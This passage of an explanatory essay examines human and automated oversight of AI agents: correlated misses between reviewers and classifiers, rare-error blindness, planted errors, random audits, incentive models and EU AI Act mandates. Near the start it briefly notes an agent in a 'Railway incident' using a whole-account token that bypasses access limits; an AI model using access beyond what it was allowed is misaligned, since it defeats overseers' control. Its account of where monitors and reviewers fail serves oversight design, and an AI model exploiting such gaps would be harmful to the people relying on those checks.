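The calculation also assumes that the safeguards fail independently. The classifier may also miss a leak through an approved server, because the leak looks ordinary. If it missed every such leak, those leaks alone would cost $100,000 a year. The company could reduce that cost by giving the agent access to less customer data, which works even if nobody spots the leak.

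The restrictions on data and the limit on changes fail if the agent can get access another way. The agent in the Railway incident used a token with access to the whole account, and a token like that would bypass both. The 48-hour undo would still work if the hosting company enforced it on its own servers and no token could switch it off.

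## Second reviewers, planted errors and random audits

The usual case for a second reviewer assumes, as the database calculation did, that safeguards fail independently. If two people each miss 20% of bad items and their misses are unrelated, only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of bad items get past both.

### When two reviewers miss the same things

Two reviewers who never speak to each other can still tend to miss the same errors, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose 80% of bad items are obvious and each reviewer misses 5% of those, while the other 20% are subtle and each reviewer misses 80% of those. Each reviewer then misses 20% of bad items overall. But both miss 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 13%, more than three times the 4% expected if their misses were independent.

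Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers allows a direct test, because a tester and the classifier each judged every dangerous command.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of all the commands, so if their misses were independent of the classifier's, they should have blocked about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed. They blocked six (5%). A number that low would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, unless many of the 116 were the same command. The commands that the classifier wrongly allowed probably looked harmless to people too.

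Adding the tester raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the tester's misses had been independent of the first reviewer's, the share would still have risen only to 90.5%, so overlap explains just part of the small gain. The tester also approved nearly everything, and so couldn't have added much to any reviewer.

Different AI models may overlap less in the errors they catch. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test with 100 errors planted in scientific papers. The errors that different models caught were "surprisingly uncorrelated". One model often caught errors that another had missed, so pooling several models worked well.

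 One model often caught errors that another had missed, so pooling several models worked well.

A second human may be less useful, because training on human judgements can make a model's errors harder for people to spot, as in Wen's experiment. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) predicts the same for AI-written research. A second person is likely to miss such errors too. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which the value of an AI's advice depends on what it adds to the information a person already has. By the same reasoning, a second reviewer should look at different evidence from the first, such as a command's effects instead of its text.

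### Relying on the other person

Reviewers who know about each other may also try less hard. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka compared 48 students flying a simulated aircraft alone with 48 two-person crews. As in Skitka's 1999 experiment, both groups had an automated aid that sometimes failed. It didn't announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Adding a second person did not significantly change either number. If the two crew members' misses had been independent, crews would have missed fewer than half as many events as people flying alone, a difference large enough that it should have been detectable with groups of this size. The co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve, so a second person with nothing else to do might have helped more.

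Skitka connects the experiment with earlier research on social loafing, the tendency to work less hard in a group. In one study, people who watched a screen for brief flashes in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people who watched alone.

Evidence from visual search is mixed on whether a second reviewer helps. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an Australian screening service where two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. It cites laboratory evidence that two searchers tend to miss the same targets. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which adding a second reader reduced misses of rare targets and another in which it didn't.

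Hiding the first reviewer's verdict stops the second from copying it, but the second still knows that someone else is checking. If both approve everything, adding more reviewers of the same kind doesn't help.

### Why people miss rare errors

Even a conscientious reviewer tends to miss things that seldom appear. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) drew attention to this problem in tasks such as looking for knives in luggage. In one simulated baggage search that Chen and Howe cite, people missed targets four times as often when 1% of bags contained one as when 50% did.

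A mobile game about airport screening shows the same pattern. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. In the database example, one action in 1,000 was bad, which is about as rare as the items the players usually missed.

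People miss rare targets partly because they adjust to what they expect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes two thresholds, one for how much evidence a person needs before calling something a target and one for how long the person searches before giving up. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence, so they miss more targets but also raise fewer false alarms. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people and attributed the misses mostly to drifting attention (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*).

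Feedback also seems to matter. Caruso and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more likely to miss road hazards when the hazards were rare, but only if they were told whether their answers were right. A developer gets similar feedback whenever an approved command does no visible harm.

### Fake weapons in real luggage

Airports counter the problem by making threats seem more common. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes software that inserts stored images of guns, knives or bombs into X-rays of passengers' bags. Screeners get feedback on whether they spotted each fake threat. Under EU rules, those who catch too few must retrain and pass a test before they can screen bags again.

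Screeners at the European airport in the study caught 88% of the fake threats, which may overstate how well they would catch real ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners, though the two figures come from different tests.

The doubt arises partly because screeners can recognise some fakes. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, they judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found such problems in 65% of images with loose items in a tray but 8% of those with a bag. Screeners who learn to look for clumsy image editing could score well without getting better at finding weapons.

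In laboratory experiments, planting extra targets has helped people find more real ones, but only of the kinds planted. Becker and colleagues had students search for rare letters among similar shapes, and sometimes added screens that always contained a target. In one experiment, the added screens raised the share of real targets found from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms. In another, people looked for both a T and an O, and when all the planted targets were one letter, they got no better at finding the other. By analogy, planting dangerous deletions might not help a reviewer notice a leaked password.

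Chen and Howe tested whether one reader with planted targets could outperform two readers without them, for the same total work. The planted targets raised the share of images containing a target from 4% to 44%. With simulated tumours, readers who had planted targets found more targets but also raised more false alarms, and there was no convincing evidence that they had become better at telling tumours from harmless spots. The experiment was small, with 14 initial readers. Raising alarms more readily can still be worthwhile when a false alarm takes up only a minute and a miss could mean losing a database.

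Planting errors also adds work. If ten of 10,000 actions are bad, raising the share of bad ones to 10% takes 1,100 planted errors. Matching Chen and Howe's 44% would take about 7,800, which would nearly double the number of prompts and probably tire the reviewer.

### Planted errors in AI oversight

Planted errors can also measure a reviewer's detection rate, which ordinary approval logs can't. *EduPanel* (2026) reports a study in which experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, including ratings the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts flagged 44% of the wrong ratings and 10% of the correct ones. They caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest.

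The experts often noticed an error without acting on it. They revised their own ratings in 21% of cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 17% where it was right. A system that records only the final decision would miss much of what they noticed.

This study measured how well people check, but did not test whether regular planted errors make them more careful. The evidence for that effect comes mainly from tasks in which people search for letters and objects, so it may not carry over to reviewing an agent's work.

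In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose testing reviewers in banks with planted errors. Software would occasionally show reviewers a wrong but harmless action, stop it from taking effect and record whether they caught it. If reviewers approved by reflex, the bank would have to classify the agent as more autonomous, regardless of its settings. The proposal is untested, and small samples would give rough results. For example, a reviewer who catches 25 of 50 planted errors could plausibly have a true detection rate from 36% to 64%.

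The planted errors also have to be hard to tell from real ones. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, suggest reusing real AI mistakes that people have already corrected, or altering correct answers to resemble such mistakes. Obvious errors are a poor test. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, the first set of errors was so basic that AI reviewers caught nearly all of them. The researchers made harder ones partly by deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how a study had calculated its main measure.

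### Random audits

An employer could also audit reviews at random and penalise anyone who had skipped one. Economists model this as an inspection game. Let g be what a reviewer gains by skipping a review unnoticed, and p what the reviewer loses if caught. If the employer audits a share q of reviews, the average gain from skipping one is:

(1 − q) × g − q × p

The reviewer's expected payoff from skipping a review is zero when the audit rate q equals g/(g + p). Below that rate, a reviewer who cares only about the payoff always skips, and above it the reviewer never does. If an audit costs the employer c and averts a loss L whenever the reviewer has skipped, auditing breaks even when reviewers skip a share c/L of reviews. These two rates are the game's equilibrium, because neither side gains by changing its behaviour.

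Suppose reading a request takes effort worth €0.50, and a reviewer caught skipping loses €9.50. An audit costs €4 and averts an average loss of €100 if the reviewer skipped the check. The employer audits 0.5/(0.5 + 9.5) = 5% of reviews, and reviewers skip 4/100 = 4% of them.

In this game, cheaper audits would reduce skipping, but a harsher penalty wouldn't, because the employer would respond by auditing less. The employer could do better still by announcing a 6% audit rate and sticking to it. Skipping would then cost the reviewer ten cents on average, so a rational reviewer would read everything. The audits would cost the employer 24 cents per request, whereas audits and undetected skipping together cost €4 in the equilibrium.

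The game fits AI oversight poorly. Careless overseers may not be calculating anything, and some people who fail to check believe they have checked. An audit can't prevent the loss if the agent has already sent the email. If the AI itself is being inspected, its mistakes usually aren't choices that depend on the audit rate, and a fine doesn't deter it as it would a person.

The model also assumes that an audit reveals whether someone did the review, but often it reveals only whether the result was right. If one request in 1,000 is bad, a reviewer who skips the review is usually right. Even if the employer audited every request, the penalty for approving a bad one would have to be about €500 to make skipping unprofitable. If the AI improved to one bad request in 10,000, the penalty would have to be about €5,000.

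### Why better AI makes vigilance more expensive

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI errors become rare. A company may then rationally skip human review and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. It can reduce the cost of oversight by using AI with predictable weaknesses, so that people know where to look.

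Yin and colleagues proved that no payment rule based only on the accuracy of the finished work avoids the problem. In their simplest example, a worker chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which costs e²/2 and catches a share e of the AI's errors. A worker paid R for each correct answer chooses e = R × the AI's error rate. If the AI is wrong once in 1,000 tasks and the amounts are in euros, full effort requires a payment of €1,000 per task.

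Planted errors make the payment affordable. If 5% of tasks contain a planted error and the worker earns a bonus B for each one corrected, the worker chooses effort e = 0.05 × B. However accurate the AI becomes, a €20 bonus is then enough to get full effort (e = 1), at an average cost of €1 per task.

This result assumes that workers respond rationally and can't spot the planted errors without checking. Yin and colleagues tested their method on real survey and protein data, but they modelled the workers' effort instead of observing it. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) describes the role of incentives in work with AI as largely unexplored. Someone also has to pay the bonuses, so they aren't an option for a developer reviewing an agent on a personal project.

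Workers may also choose whether to use the AI. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it without checking. In the paper's main numerical example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success is worth 14 points more to the worker than failure, so the expected value of the outcome is 0.10 × 14 = 1.4 points lower when the worker delegates without checking than when they do the task by hand.

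Someone who is poor at checking therefore works by hand if the effort costs less than 1.4 points and otherwise delegates everything, so two workers with effort costs of 1.3 and 1.5 points make opposite choices. The employer has more at stake, 26 points per task, and would prefer both to work by hand. Small differences in the ability to check can cause similarly abrupt changes, and a more accurate AI can make some workers' results worse because they delegate too much. The model produces this outcome without assuming laziness or bias, but it remains a theory of how rational workers would behave.

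### Laws that require a human check

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop it.

Teaching people about automation bias may solve only part of the problem. When Skitka did this, the number of wrong instructions participants followed fell from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but the training had no effect on how many unannounced events they missed. Neither telling people that they must verify instructions nor displaying the word "Verify" significantly reduced either kind of error.

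The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a street camera against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

Having two reviewers check a match separately should prevent one from copying the other, but both still compare the same faces. A search through millions of photos returns the people who look most like the person being searched for, so its false matches are likely to fool both reviewers. Two approvals are therefore weaker evidence than multiplying the reviewers' error rates would suggest.

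As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to most high-risk uses from August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the two dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

Ben Green, a public policy scholar, criticised such mandates in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green reviewed 41 policies and argued that people generally can't do the oversight these policies expect. A mandate can then make a flawed system seem safe enough to use and shift blame for its mistakes from the agency and vendor to the person who approved the output. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works before relying on it.

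One reply is that lawmakers can improve the mandates instead of abandoning them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) sets out what overseers need, including visible signs of trouble and the time, skill and authority to intervene. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, warns that required review can become "procedural theater" and wants agencies to test whether people still detect failures after using a system repeatedly. Planting errors is one way to run such a test. This reply accepts much of Green's criticism, since a mandate that requires such evidence is close to what Green proposed.

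Another reply is that weak oversight is acceptable if the AI makes fewer mistakes than people do. Naito (2026) answers in *Flow-by-Flow* that the total number of serious failures also matters, and that it can rise if AI output grows faster than the error rate falls. That is a good reason to limit output, but it doesn't show that a person who approves everything makes the system safer.

Even good reviewers need enough time. Naito cites evidence that when patent examiners get fewer hours per application, they search less and grant more and weaker patents. Hiring more reviewers helps only temporarily if the work keeps growing. At 30% growth a year, doubling an otherwise fixed staff delays overload by 2.6 years.
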